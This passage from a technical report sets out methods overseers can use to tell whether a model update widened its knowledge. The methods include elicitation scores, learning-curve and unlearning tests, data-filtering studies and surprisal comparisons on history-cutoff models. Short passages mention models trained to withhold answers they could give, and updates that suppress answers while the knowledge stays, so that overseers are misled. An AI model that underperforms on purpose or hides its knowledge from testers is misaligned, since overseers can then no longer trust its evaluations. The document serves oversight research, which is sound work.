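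The perplexity gap may overstate how much history the model knew. A flying man is improbable in most texts, so a model could assign high perplexity to a sentence about one without knowing anything about the emperor involved. Chen and colleagues repeated the test on seven other models in English and Japanese, and the gap appeared in five of them. The two smallest Japanese models had higher perplexity on the real events than on the invented ones, which shows that the choice of sentences can strongly affect the result. The higher rate of "I do not know" on familiar questions is also weak evidence, since it comes from seven snapshots of a single training run. But none of the eight models gave that answer significantly more often on unfamiliar questions.

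Many deployed systems have been trained to admit ignorance, so their admissions may be more informative. But an update can still make them more or less likely to admit it. This is a weakness in tests such as *SCIENCEMETER*, which classifies a claim as unknown partly by whether the model asks for more information. An update that makes the radiology model more cautious could move many claims from correct to unknown without removing anything it knew.

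### Instructions to ignore what the model knows

A supplier might try to narrow a system by telling it, for example, to use only its knowledge of radiology. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a similar instruction. They gave nine models yes-or-no questions from forecasting tournaments and told them to use only what they could have known before January 1, 2023. About 200 of the questions had been settled before any of the models' training cutoffs, so the models had probably seen the outcomes. Another 276 were settled after all the cutoffs. If the instruction worked, the models should have forecast both groups equally well.

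The researchers scored each forecast with the Brier score, where p is the probability the model gave to "yes" and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (p − y)²

Lower scores are better, and a model that always answers 50% scores 0.25. The instruction closed 48% of the gap between the two groups overall, but 91% for business questions and only 33% for politics, possibly because models learn heavily reported events more deeply.

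Reading the models' written reasoning did not reveal the problem. In models trained for step-by-step reasoning, 98.8% of the reasoning the researchers checked contained no reference to later events, yet the gap between the two groups was larger for these models (0.097) than for the others (0.067).

The gap could also arise if the later questions were harder. To check, Li and colleagues compared two models on the same questions from late 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data ran to about the end of that year, scored 0.136. GPT-5.1, with a September 2024 cutoff, did worse, scoring 0.204, although it had done slightly better than DeepSeek on questions that neither could have seen. This comparison involves only two models, but the difference between them is about as large as the average gap in the main experiment, so question difficulty is unlikely to explain most of that gap.

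An instruction to stay within radiology might similarly stop a system from mentioning other subjects while its knowledge of them still affects its answers. The result also suggests testing with a task that depends on the knowledge, such as a forecast, which can reveal what a direct question does not. A model may also underperform deliberately. In *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) trained a model to withhold answers it could otherwise give.

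### How much a wrong answer counts

A wrong answer is still some evidence of ignorance, and how much depends on how good the test is at drawing out knowledge. Let k be the probability, before the test, that the model knows a fact, and let a be the share of known facts that the test draws out. Ignoring lucky guesses:

probability that the model knows the fact after a wrong answer = k(1 − a) ÷ (1 − ka)

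Suppose a tester initially thinks a model is as likely to know a fact as not. If the test draws out one in twelve of the facts the model knows, which may be the figure for untuned talkie, a wrong answer lowers the probability that the model knows the fact only from 50% to 48%. If the test draws out 60% of known facts, the probability falls to 29%, and if it draws out 95%, the probability falls to about 5%. Testers can estimate this share using positive controls, as long as the controls resemble the test questions in obscurity, wording and answer length.

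An overseer who compares versions can be misled in the same way. A version's score is roughly the share of facts it knows multiplied by the share of those facts that the test draws out, and an update can change either share. The table uses invented figures for the radiology model's knowledge of tax law.

| Version | Facts known | Share drawn out | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference version | 20% | 30% | 6% |
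| Update that only improves access | 20% | 60% | 12% |
| Update that only teaches | 40% | 30% | 12% |
| Update that only suppresses answers | 20% | 5% | 1% |
| Update that teaches and suppresses | 40% | 15% | 6% |

An update that only improves access to existing knowledge looks the same as real widening. An update that only suppresses answers looks like narrowing, although the knowledge is still there and a later update could make it accessible again. The last row is the most worrying for an overseer, because the model has learned twice as much tax law as it knew before but its score has not changed.

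### Constant effort and best effort

Overseers can reduce these errors by putting the same elicitation effort into both versions, so that a gain cannot come from trying harder with the new one.

But the same effort can work much better on one version than on another. A plain question suits an instruction-tuned model, while an untuned model may need several worked examples before it answers at all. Testers who asked talkie the same plain questions before and after tuning would record a gain of 31.6 points under the strict rule, but they could not tell how much of it was new knowledge.

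Testers should therefore also report a best-effort score for each version, the highest score they can get from it within a fixed budget. For an untuned model, they might write prompts in the style of its training text and try candidate answers as well as open questions. For a tuned one, they might reword the request or ask for the answer as part of a larger task. If a gain under constant effort mostly disappears under best effort, it was mostly a gain in access to existing knowledge.

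Searching for the best prompt inflates the score. If testers try twenty prompts on 400 four-option questions and the model guesses independently each time, the best of the twenty scores will be about 4 percentage points above chance on average. Testers can avoid this by choosing the prompt on one half of the questions and reporting the score on the other half.

A larger problem is that a best-effort score gives only a minimum for what a version knows. Suppose both versions know 35% of the answers about a subject, but testers can draw out only 20% from the reference version and 30% from the update. The best-effort score rises by 10 points even though the update knows no more than the reference version. A higher best-effort score is stronger evidence of widening than a higher score on one fixed test, but it can still mean only that testers drew out more of what the system already knew. An unchanged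 best-effort score is also stronger evidence that nothing widened, but only for knowledge the testers can reach with the access they have. Testers who have the weights can train a copy to draw out its knowledge, but that training may also teach it the subject.

Best-effort testing also requires a working copy of the reference version. Saved answers are enough to repeat the original comparison, but if testers find a better prompt a year later, they need the reference version itself to try it on. Telling the current version to answer as it would have before the updates is not a safe substitute, because a similar instruction failed in the experiments of Li and colleagues.

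## How quickly a model learns a subject as evidence of what it knew

Testers who can train copies of a model have another source of evidence, which is how fast each copy learns. A model that already knows some tax law should need fewer examples to do well on tax questions than a model that has never read any, even if both fail the same questions at the start. For the radiology system, a test might run as follows:

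1. Collect 2,000 questions on tax law and hold out 500 of them, so that no copy trains on those.
2. Make fresh copies of the reference version and the current version, and train both on the other 1,500 questions in the same order.
3. Pause after 10, 30, 100, 300 and 1,000 questions and score each copy on the held-out questions. These scores form a learning curve.
4. Repeat with different random seeds and several learning rates (the learning rate sets the size of each adjustment to the weights), because the best rate for one version may suit the other badly.
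5. Compare how many training questions each version needed to reach the same held-out score.

If the reference version needs 600 training questions to learn a subject and the current version needs 100, the current version probably knew more about it beforehand. The method requires the weights of both versions, or a supplier willing to run the training. It tests only the model itself, so it would miss knowledge, such as tax law, that the system had gained through a document store.

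### Revealing knowledge or supplying it

A rising learning curve is ambiguous, because training can reveal knowledge the model already had or supply knowledge it lacked. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out that both processes can start from the same score and both can raise it. What should differ is how much the model has to take from the training material. They measure this with surprisal, the negative log of the probability that the model gives to the right answer. For n training answers:

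excess description length = (total surprisal on the n answers, each measured just before the model trains on it) − n × (the final model's average surprisal on held-out answers)

Suppose two versions start by guessing on four-option questions, with a surprisal of 2 bits per answer, and both end at 0.5 bits. If the first version's surprisal falls steadily to that level over 20 questions, its excess description length is about 15 bits. If the second version's surprisal takes 600 questions to fall the same way, the figure is about 450 bits. The first version needed far less information from the training set, which suggests that it already had most of what it needed. A version that learns nothing also has an excess description length of about zero, so testers have to check the final surprisal as well.

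A system can learn a subject quickly for reasons other than already knowing it. Donoway and colleagues use small mathematical models to show that a system improves early in training by learning the answer format, separately from learning the subject, and that a single example can teach it a lot when the answers follow a simple rule. Testers can reduce the effect of format learning by first training both versions on the format with questions from another subject.

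A stronger control is to test the model on facts absent from the material used to retrain it. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) used this control to study unlearning, a family of methods meant to remove chosen knowledge from a trained model. They chose facts that are practically impossible to infer from one another, such as the years of twentieth-century events, and applied unlearning to all of them. They then retrained the model on 628 of the facts and tested it on 157 others. When the facts came from the model's original training, accuracy on those 157 returned to at least 88% of its level before unlearning. The model could not have inferred the 157 facts from the 628, so its weights must still have held most of them.

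This reasoning fails if the training facts help a model infer the test facts. Deeb and Roger therefore require that the same training not raise the test score of a model that had never seen either set before. An overseer rarely has such a model, but invented facts can serve a similar purpose. Deeb and Roger made up names and birth years for one of their datasets, so they could be confident that no model already knew them and that no fact revealed another.

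Training a model on unrelated text can show what it already knew about a subject, because that text can't teach it the missing facts. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, found that such training restored almost all the performance that two unlearning methods had suppressed, so the models must have kept the knowledge.

An overseer can apply these controls to both versions of the radiology model. If training on some tax facts raises the current version's score on unrelated tax facts but doesn't raise the reference version's, the current version has probably gained knowledge. If both versions improve equally, the training has revealed knowledge both already had. However, the test may be less sensitive to facts learned after deployment, because a deployed model learns them in later rounds of training. Deeb and Roger's results suggest that, after unlearning, facts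 from a later round are harder to bring back than facts from the original training.

### Models that never read the subject

The best way to check the method is to use a model whose ignorance has a known cause. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained a set of 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They trained one model on unfiltered text and the others on text filtered to remove documents likely to cover potentially dangerous biology. The strict filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a list of 6,178, which removed about 8% of documents from the main stage of training and 9% from a shorter final stage. A looser version added a classifier in the final stage to let harmless documents back in.

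| Model | Multiple choice | Options scored separately | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Strict filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Looser filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |

The first two columns cover questions about the filtered biology, where guessing scores 25%. In the second column, the model never sees the options together, and its answer is the option it gives the highest probability, adjusted for length. The filtered models scored close to chance on this test but 9 or 10 points above chance on multiple choice. O'Brien and colleagues had already removed 405 multiple-choice questions that three other models could answer without reading the question. The remaining advantage may come from subtler clues in the options, or from ordinary biology that the filter left in.

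The filtered models might have scored lower because the filter had also removed examples of multiple-choice tests. To check, the researchers trained the unfiltered model and the looser-filter model on about 99,000 multiple-choice items from other subjects. Both gained about 2 points and the gap between them stayed at roughly 10 points, so unfamiliarity with the format does not explain the gap.

O'Brien and colleagues then measured how the models responded to further training. In one test, they trained the models on up to 305 million tokens of papers about the filtered biology, across 10,000 steps. They report that the filtered models resisted relearning throughout, whereas other researchers had typically needed only several hundred steps to undo methods that suppress knowledge after pretraining. In a second test, they trained the models on Wikipedia text, and the filtered models' biology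 scores did not change. They also suppressed the unfiltered model's knowledge by disrupting its internal activations on biology text, but the same Wikipedia training quickly restored that knowledge. Training on unrelated text therefore distinguished a model whose knowledge had been suppressed from models that had never acquired it.

O'Brien and colleagues trained filtered models on biology papers that another AI system had rewritten to contain errors. They expected this to make the models more ignorant, but it often raised their scores. The researchers suspect that the false papers made the models familiar enough with biological language to exploit clues in the questions. When a tester trains a model on a subject, its score may rise for the same reason, even if it has learned no correct facts.

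### Twenty times slower

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained models of four sizes on educational web pages, after removing the most medical documents, which made up 20% of the tokens. They also suppressed medical knowledge in some models by taking one step, every 50 training steps, that made the model worse at predicting a sample of the removed documents. They then trained each model on PubMed, a collection of biomedical papers. Their main measure was the number of tokens each model needed to match an unfiltered model's loss (average surprisal) on held-out PubMed text.

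| Parameters | Filtering alone | Filtering and suppression | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million tokens | 0.39 million tokens | 3.1 |
| 224 million | 0.12 million tokens | 0.47 million tokens | 4.1 |
| 521 million | 0.12 million tokens | 1.58 million tokens | 13.5 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 million tokens | 2.09 million tokens | 20.4 |

The largest suppressed model had trained on more medical text than the filtered one, though only to predict it badly, so it did not necessarily start with much less medical knowledge. It may have had less medical knowledge left over from the remaining web pages, or it may have organized its knowledge in a way that made medicine harder to learn. Glarou and Jaggi leave this question open.

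Even the slowest model caught up after 2.09 million tokens, about 0.01% of its pretraining text, and the filtered model needed only about 100,000, roughly the length of a novel. The unfiltered model had read roughly 4 billion tokens of the kind the filter removed, and 100,000 tokens can't contain all that medicine. The filtered model probably caught up by learning the vocabulary and style of PubMed papers, so equal loss on this text does not mean equal medical knowledge.

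Performance on medical questions supports this reading. Glarou and Jaggi kept training the largest suppressed model well past the point where it matched the unfiltered model's PubMed loss, and it still did worse on the questions than the filtered model. A tester should therefore plot learning curves for performance on questions as well as for loss on text.

The experiment also shows that a model with a low initial test score can still learn the subject quickly. Glarou and Jaggi gave another filtered model of the largest size a standard unlearning treatment after pretraining. It started out worse on medical questions than the suppressed model, but it reached the target after only 0.15 million PubMed tokens, about a fourteenth as many as the suppressed model needed.

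### The same function in different weights

Slow learning can also come from the way a model's weights are arranged. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) show that two models can give identical outputs for every input and still learn at very different speeds. Their simplest example has two weights, a and b, and one input X, which is always 1 or −1:

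output = a × b × X

The task is to output X itself, so the model must reach ab = 1. Its loss is ½(ab − 1)². Gradient descent, the basic method for training neural networks, changes each weight in proportion to how much a small change in it would reduce the loss. With learning rate η, one step is:

- a increases by η(1 − ab)b
- b increases by η(1 − ab)a

If a model starts with a = 0 and b = 1, its output is always 0, which reveals nothing about X. With η = 1, the first step raises a to 1 and leaves b unchanged, so the model has learned the task perfectly. If a model starts with a = 0 and b = 0, its output is also always 0, but training changes neither a nor b, so the model never learns. No test of outputs could distinguish the two models before training.

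Less extreme cases are more relevant to real models. With a = 0 and b = 0.1, the first step raises a only to 0.1, which makes ab 0.01. In general, multiplying one weight by a number c and dividing the other by c leaves their product unchanged. But gradient descent now moves the first weight 1/c² times as fast and the second c² times as fast, measured on their original scales. Trying several learning rates helps, since a rate of 100 would solve this example in one step. But a large model has billions of weights, and a single learning rate can't correct for a rescaling that slows some and speeds up others.

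Rosati and colleagues tested the idea on two of O'Brien and colleagues' models, the unfiltered one and the one with the strict filter. They rescaled some of each model's weights without changing its outputs, then trained both models on biology questions for 293 steps.

| Model | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on held-out questions | Median steps to 60% on training questions |
|---|---|---|---|
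| Unfiltered, original scale | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Filtered, original scale | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |

The rescaled unfiltered model learned more slowly than the original filtered model, although it had been trained on all the biology text, so slow learning doesn't prove that knowledge is missing. The results only partly support Rosati and colleagues' further claim that the resistance O'Brien and colleagues found was an artifact of how the weights were scaled. Even after rescaling, the filtered model scored 6 points below the original unfiltered one on held-out questions. Accuracy on training questions is less informative because it partly measures memorization. With three runs per model and standard deviations of 2 to 5 points, the size of the remaining gap is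 uncertain. The experiment also used far less training than O'Brien and colleagues did. And rescaling doesn't change the models' outputs, so it can't explain why the filtered models knew less biology before any further training.

The order of training can have a similar effect. In another of Rosati and colleagues' examples, a model is a single number that starts at 0. It is trained once on an example whose answer is 1 or −1, then on many examples whose answer is 0. If each step moves the number halfway to the answer, ten later examples shrink its size from 0.5 to about 0.0005. Its sign still records the first answer exactly, but the model would need almost as much training to relearn that answer as one that had never seen it. In experiments on a small language model, relearning also tended to be faster when the relevant material came later in training. If the radiology model was trained on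 tax law in January and then only on reports until September, its head start might have mostly disappeared even though the information was still in its weights.

An update can change how fast a model learns everything, which an overseer could mistake for prior knowledge of one subject. Testers can check for this by also training both versions on control subjects, including one made of invented facts. If the current version learns tax law six times as fast as the reference version, but both versions learn the invented facts at the same speed, prior knowledge of tax law is a likely explanation. If the current version learns both subjects six times as fast, the update has probably made the model easier to train. This comparison is more reliable after a small update than after a change of base model, which changes all the weights.

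### What a model concludes from a few examples

Learning speed does not show whether a model's knowledge is a list of facts or a world model. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) test for a world model by looking at how a model extends a small amount of new training to cases it hasn't seen. Many rules fit any small dataset, and the rule a model tends to settle on is called its inductive bias. Someone who understands gravity and sees a few measurements of force will try rules that involve mass and distance. A model that has learned the same physics should make guesses that depend on the same quantities.

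Vafa and colleagues trained a 109-million-parameter model on 10 million simulated sequences of planets moving around a sun. Its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in planets' positions in solar systems it had not seen. They made 100 small datasets in which the right answer was a simple function of the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities, which together determine the orbits. They trained a copy of the model on each dataset and compared that copy's predictions across new orbits. The copies often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in nearly the same state.

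A second test asked for the force on each planet. Newton's law makes it proportional to the two masses multiplied together and divided by the square of the distance:

F ∝ m₁m₂ ÷ r²

After training on 1% of the true forces in our own solar system, the model predicted the rest badly. It was next trained on forces from 10,000 solar systems, and a program that searches for formulas looked for the rule its predictions followed. Across five separate samples of solar systems, the program found five different rules, none of them Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. A comparison model given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered the right law every time.

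The comparison model had an advantage, because an orbit reveals very little about the planet's own mass. A light planet and a heavy one follow almost the same path around a much heavier sun, so the orbit model may have lacked a number it needed to calculate the force. But that would not explain why its rules handled distance so badly, or why a similar failure appeared in the board game Othello. There, Vafa and colleagues gave each board position a random label of 0 or 1, trained models on a few of the labels and scored them on two measures:

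- respecting state = how often two move sequences that lead to the same board get the same prediction
- distinguishing state = how often two move sequences that lead to different boards get different predictions

A transformer (the usual design for language models) trained on 20 million Othello games chose a legal move about 90% of the time. It scored 0.70 on the first measure and 0.62 on the second, while an identical network with no Othello training scored 0.71 and 0.84. Four other designs scored higher on the first measure after Othello training but lower on the second. The models seemed to treat boards as alike when they allowed the same next moves, which is enough to play legally but not to determine where every piece is.

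Fast learning of clinic locations would therefore not show that the radiology model had anything like a map of them. Testers could look for a map by inventing a label, such as "blue" for every clinic north of a river, and training copies of the current and reference versions on the labels of twenty clinics. If only the current version extends the label to other clinics north of the river, and the same happens with many other invented labels, the update has probably taught the model some connected geography. If neither version extends the labels, the current one may still have learned which town each clinic is in.

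## Prediction loss on text from other domains

Measuring how well a model predicts text takes much less effort than retraining copies of it, which requires time and the supplier's cooperation. If an update has taught the radiology model some tax law, the model should give higher probabilities to the words of a tax guide than the reference version does. The model writes nothing during this test, so refusals, cut-off answers and misread instructions can't hide its knowledge, and nobody has to write or mark questions.

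An overseer might run the test like this:

1. Collect about 200 pages on each of twenty subjects outside radiology, from documents that neither version has trained on.
2. Feed the pages to both versions and record the probability that each gives to every token.
3. Work out each version's average loss on each subject.
4. Divide the current version's loss by the reference version's. A result of 0.90 for tax law means that the current version's loss on tax text is 10% lower.

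For this test, the supplier has to return token probabilities for text that the overseer provides, not just for text the model writes. Like the training tests, this one misses anything in a document store unless the system retrieves documents during the test.

### Bits per byte

The loss here is average surprisal. For a single token:

surprisal = −log₂(probability the model gave to the token)

A token with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a token with a probability of one eighth has 3 bits. The probabilities of successive tokens multiply, so their surprisals add up to the surprisal of the whole passage. Software usually reports the total in nats, which use natural logarithms, and Luo and colleagues convert it as follows:

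bits per byte = (total surprisal in nats) ÷ (ln 2 × length of the text in bytes)

A plain English letter or space is one byte, so a paragraph of 1,000 letters and spaces with a total surprisal of 900 bits scores 0.9 bits per byte. Dividing by bytes matters most when the supplier changes the base model. If one model splits a sentence into 20 tokens and another splits it into 25, the second has a lower surprisal per token even when their totals are equal. Perplexity has the same problem because it is 2 raised to the power of the average surprisal per token.

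### Relative surprisal

Some text is harder to predict than other text, whatever a model knows. Alex Liu (2026), in *Lüshi-1840*, deals with this by dividing a model's surprisal by that of a reference model on the same passages. For a model M, a reference model R and a set of passages S:

- h_M(S) = (total bits of surprisal for M on S) ÷ (number of characters in S)
- r_M(S) = h_M(S) ÷ h_R(S)

The reference model is an unrelated general-purpose model used for comparison, not the system's own reference version. Suppose the radiology model scores 0.90 bits per byte on tax law and 0.72 on geography, while the reference model scores 0.75 and 0.60. The radiology model's relative surprisal is 1.2 on both, so its lower score on geography doesn't show that it knows geography better.

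Differences of this size are common. Yi-1.5-9B, a modern general-purpose model, scored 5.02 bits per character on a Chinese history of the years 1368 to 1644 and 3.80 on court annals of 1821 to 1840. Raw surprisal can even be lower on documents a model can't have seen in training. *Reading or Remembering?* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) tested models with known training cutoffs on statements and minutes from the US Federal Reserve. The models mostly gave higher probabilities to documents from after their cutoffs than to earlier ones, because the Fed's language had changed over the decades.

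An overseer who can run both versions on the same passages doesn't need a reference model to compare them, because the reference model cancels out (r_A ÷ r_B = h_A ÷ h_B). The overseer does need a reference model to compare results on different texts, for example if the old test passages have leaked into the training data and the old version can no longer be run on new ones.

### English models that stop at 1930 and 1913

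Researchers can use models with a deliberate knowledge cutoff to test whether surprisal rises where knowledge should be missing. Levine and colleagues measured the surprisal of talkie, which has a 1930 cutoff, on nearly 5,000 short descriptions of dated events from a *New York Times* feature. Surprisal rose for events after the cutoff, most sharply for those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then leveled off.

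Talkie nevertheless has some knowledge of the Second World War, and Levine and colleagues report that an earlier 7-billion-parameter version clearly had knowledge of Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the New Deal. Each point on their curve averages a decade of events, so a few familiar events barely affect it.

Luo and colleagues ran a similar test on 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines, covering 1700 to 2025. They put each description after a question asking what the model thought of the event, and scored only the description and the year. Surprisal for the historical models began to rise around their cutoffs. For a modern Llama model, it stayed flat and then fell slightly for recent decades, so later descriptions are not harder to predict in general. The table gives bits per byte.

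| Model | Events before its cutoff | Events after its cutoff | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie, before tuning | 1.138 | 1.605 | 1.41 |
| Talkie, after tuning | 1.320 | 1.870 | 1.42 |
| TypewriterLM, before tuning | 1.235 | 1.604 | 1.30 |
| TypewriterLM, tuned on about 1,000 examples | 1.958 | 2.540 | 1.30 |
| TypewriterLM, tuned on about 288,000 examples | 1.227 | 1.616 | 1.32 |
| TimeCapsuleLLM (cutoff 1875) | 1.650 | 1.960 | 1.19 |

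Tuning TypewriterLM on about 1,000 examples raised its surprisal on earlier events by 59%, but also more than tripled its relaxed recall of them. An overseer who looked only at loss would have concluded that the model had lost much of its historical knowledge. The ratio of surprisal between earlier and later events did not change, which suggests that the tuning made this kind of text less probable in general. As with question scores, a change that affects every subject about equally is more likely to reflect style or format than knowledge.

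A low ratio does not prove a leak either. TimeCapsuleLLM has the lowest ratio in the table, but it recalled none of the earlier events under the strict rule. If a model has little knowledge of either period, its predictions worsen less at its cutoff.

Luo and colleagues say that surprisal can't rule out leakage, and their question test found some. TypewriterLM, which has a 1913 cutoff, correctly stated that Czechoslovakia became a republic in 1918. They traced this to a volume of *Mineral Resources of the United States*. Their filter dated each serial by the year it began, in this case 1882, so later volumes passed. An earlier version described the Civil Rights Act of 1964, probably because of a congressional journal that began in 1789.

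Under the relaxed rule, no model recalled more than 0.9% of later events. If 1% of later events had leaked into TypewriterLM's training and their surprisal had fallen to the average for earlier events, the average for later events would have dropped from 1.604 to 1.600, a change too small to notice on a chart.

### A Chinese model that stops at 1840

Lüshi-1840 provides the most careful test of this method so far. It is a 983-million-parameter model that Liu trained on 12,262 Chinese books written before 1840. Most of these books carry no publication date. Liu's first attempt assigned each book to the first dynasty named in its opening lines, which placed the works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, in the sixth-century Liang dynasty. For the second attempt, Liu had a language model date the books from their titles and opening passages, then deleted paragraphs that contained later reign names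 or other signs of modern editing.

The main test text is the annals in *Qingshi gao*, a history of the Qing dynasty compiled between 1914 and 1927. The annals cover 1645 to 1911 year by year, so a single work describes events before and after the cutoff. The work is not in the training corpus, but many of its sources are.

With the modern model Qwen2.5-7B as the reference, Lüshi-1840's relative surprisal was 0.96 for events up to 1820 and 1.33 for events after 1840, an after/before ratio of 1.38. For four modern models, the ratio was between 0.99 and 1.01. Replacing the reference with any of four others left Lüshi-1840's ratio at 1.38 or 1.39.

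Liu estimated the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the annals. Resampling individual years gave a 95% interval of 1.36 to 1.41, but resampling whole decades widened it to 1.33 to 1.44, because neighboring years are not independent. Pages from one tax guide are not independent either, so an overseer should resample whole documents.

Relative surprisal rose gradually, starting before 1840. The last column gives the share of six-character sequences in the annals that also occur in the training text.

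| Events described | Relative surprisal | Overlap with training text |
|---|---|---|
| 1645–1820 | 0.96 | 17% |
| 1820s | 1.04 | 13% |
| 1830s | 1.10 | 10% |
| 1840s | 1.20 | 9% |
| 1850s | 1.31 | 2–4% |

Most of the corpus's Qing material comes from court chronicles that end in 1820, and the model's surprisal on the annals rises as their sources overlap less with the training text. The test therefore measures how well the training text covers those sources, and by that measure the model's knowledge ends closer to 1820 than to 1840.

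### Adding later sources to a controlled model

Models trained on older text also showed a rise after 1840, even when their corpora did not end in that year. Lüshi-old, the product of the first attempt, had a ratio of 1.09. To isolate the effect of sources, Liu trained smaller models of 294 million parameters with the same design and training schedule. One used the corpus that ends at 1840, and another used that corpus plus 34.3 million characters of later court records and books, which made it 2.7% larger.

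Adding the court records cut the after/before ratio from 1.326 to 1.159, removing about half of the excess over 1. Dividing the first model's surprisal by the second's compares them directly, without a modern reference model. The two surprisals were within 2% of each other in every decade from the 1360s to the 1810s. The first model's surprisal was 7% higher in the 1820s, when the added court records begin, 9% higher in the 1830s, and 10–20% higher from the 1840s on.

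This is very close to what an overseer would do with two versions of a system, and it worked well here. A tester who didn't know what the update contained could have seen that it concerned events from the 1820s onward. The gap is also clearly larger than training noise. When Liu retrained the first model on the same corpus, the two runs differed by at most 3% in any decade.

An accidental check supports the result. A packing error left the court records for 1821 to 1861 out of an earlier build of the extended corpus. The model trained on that build had 5–10% higher surprisal than the extended model on text from the 1820s to 1850s, and its surprisal was within 3% of the extended model's for every other decade.

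The remaining excess has no settled explanation. Overlap between the annals and the extended corpus is still only 12% after 1840, compared with 18% before 1820. Qwen2.5-7B may itself predict text about the late Qing better than text about earlier periods. Liu also trained the extended model only once.

### Style and overlap with the training text

Real updates change more than one thing at a time, and familiarity with a style can look like knowledge of a subject. Liu trained a third small model on a corpus with no books labeled as Qing. Its surprisal on events after 1840 was 17% higher than that of the model with the 1840 cutoff, although neither model's training data covered those years. The model with the 1840 cutoff had, however, been trained on the prose of Qing officials.

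Style also created a false boundary. Lüshi-old's relative surprisal jumped at 1644 because the test text changed there from a Ming history to *Qingshi gao*. Its corpus also effectively ended at 1644, so the jump could be mistaken for a correct detection. But *Qingshi gao* partly covers 1616 to 1643 as well, and Lüshi-old scored 1.27 on those annals, compared with 1.04 on the Ming history for the same years.

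Even spelling can affect the after/before ratio. In Lüshi-1840's training text, one common character appears in a form that most modern editions don't use, and the modern form is twice as frequent in the earlier annals as in the later ones. The ratio was 1.34 before Liu converted the test text to the spelling and punctuation of the corpus, and 1.38 afterward.

Luo and colleagues found that style had a large effect in English on HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the most plausible ending for a short description. Removing questions on modern topics hardly changed the scores. Rewriting the remaining questions in an older style and setting (for example, replacing cookies with biscuits baked at the hearth) lowered the modern Qwen3-4B's score from 66.2% to 54.0% and raised TypewriterLM's from 36.2% to 40.0%. *Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark of how well models represent the past, reports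 that modern models can even score below chance when the test ranks long answers by likelihood, because they may assign a higher probability to modern-sounding answers than to authentic ones.

Newer models can have lower loss on text that requires no newer knowledge. In *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, He, Lv and colleagues (2025) trained a series of models with cutoffs from 1999 to 2024, then tuned them on conversations filtered to contain only what people could have known before 2000. Models with later cutoffs generally had lower losses on held-out conversations of the same kind. Facts about events after 2000 can't have helped much. The conversations came largely from datasets released in the 2020s, so the later models may have had lower losses because they were more familiar with how people write now.

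The radiology model could show the same effect if its monthly corrections began to include formal letters to insurers. Its loss on tax guides, leases and court rulings might then fall because they share the letters' formal phrasing. An overseer can check for this by measuring loss on formal passages about other subjects and on conversational passages about tax law. If loss falls on formal text about every subject but not on conversational text about tax law, the model has learned a style.

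Overlap between the test passages and the training data is another source of false alarms, because a model can predict a passage well by having memorized it. One small model, trained on a collection that includes *Qingshi gao*, had the lowest surprisal of any model on the annals from 1645 on. The test passages should therefore be ones the model has not trained on.

Inferring what a model was trained on from low loss is also risky. Arunkumar and colleagues tested this on OLMo-2, whose training text is public. They searched that text for distinctive 14-word phrases from the Fed's documents and compared the results with Min-K%, a score based on the least probable fifth of a document's tokens. The score distinguished short statements from long minutes fairly well, but among documents of the same type and year, it did not reliably separate those in the training text from those that were not.

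### Late material that no test detected

Liu's deletion rules had removed thousands of late reign names, but a search for different markers found later material in the corpus. At least four whole books appear to date from after 1840, one medical classic contains 2,741 notes by its 1924 editor, and some Buddhist texts end with remarks by Japanese copyists dated as late as 1928. Lüshi-1840 was trained on all of this material, and Liu concludes that none of the tests applied to the model would detect it.

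The smooth surprisal curve is therefore compatible with a corpus that contains twentieth-century text. *Agent Verifiers in Counterfactual Analysis* (2026) notes, for a related kind of test, that a clean result may only mean the test is insensitive. Liu's extended model is a positive control showing that the test can detect 34.3 million added characters, but the four late books come to only about 0.64 million, roughly a fiftieth of that.

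A test on one well-chosen character had caught the contamination in Lüshi-old, which hundreds of thousands of characters of annals had not revealed. Given the Qing reign names in order up to the one current in 1840, Lüshi-old ranked the first character of the next reign name as the most probable continuation, while Lüshi-1840 ranks it 203rd.

### How an average hides one subject

Average loss can hide a gain in one subject, just as an average question score can. Suppose tax law makes up 1% of a test corpus, its average loss is the same as that of the other subjects, and an update lowers loss on tax text by 10% while leaving average loss elsewhere unchanged:

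change in total loss = 1% × 10% = 0.1%

If the loss on the whole corpus started at 0.8000 bits per byte, it would now be 0.7992. Liu's two training runs on identical text differed by up to 3% in some decades, so a 0.1% change in the total would be too small to distinguish from variation between runs. A 10% change on the tax passages alone would be larger than that variation.

An overseer should therefore report loss separately for each subject. Published splits are often too coarse for this. *Cracks in the Foundation* (2026), for example, splits text by source, including books, scientific papers, Reddit and Wikipedia, but Reddit and Wikipedia each cover nearly every subject. A split by subject also needs similar types of document in each group, or differences in style will look like differences in knowledge. *Perplexity-Aware Data Scaling Law* (2025) applies a similar idea during training,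 treating high perplexity on a domain's text as a sign of a knowledge gap.

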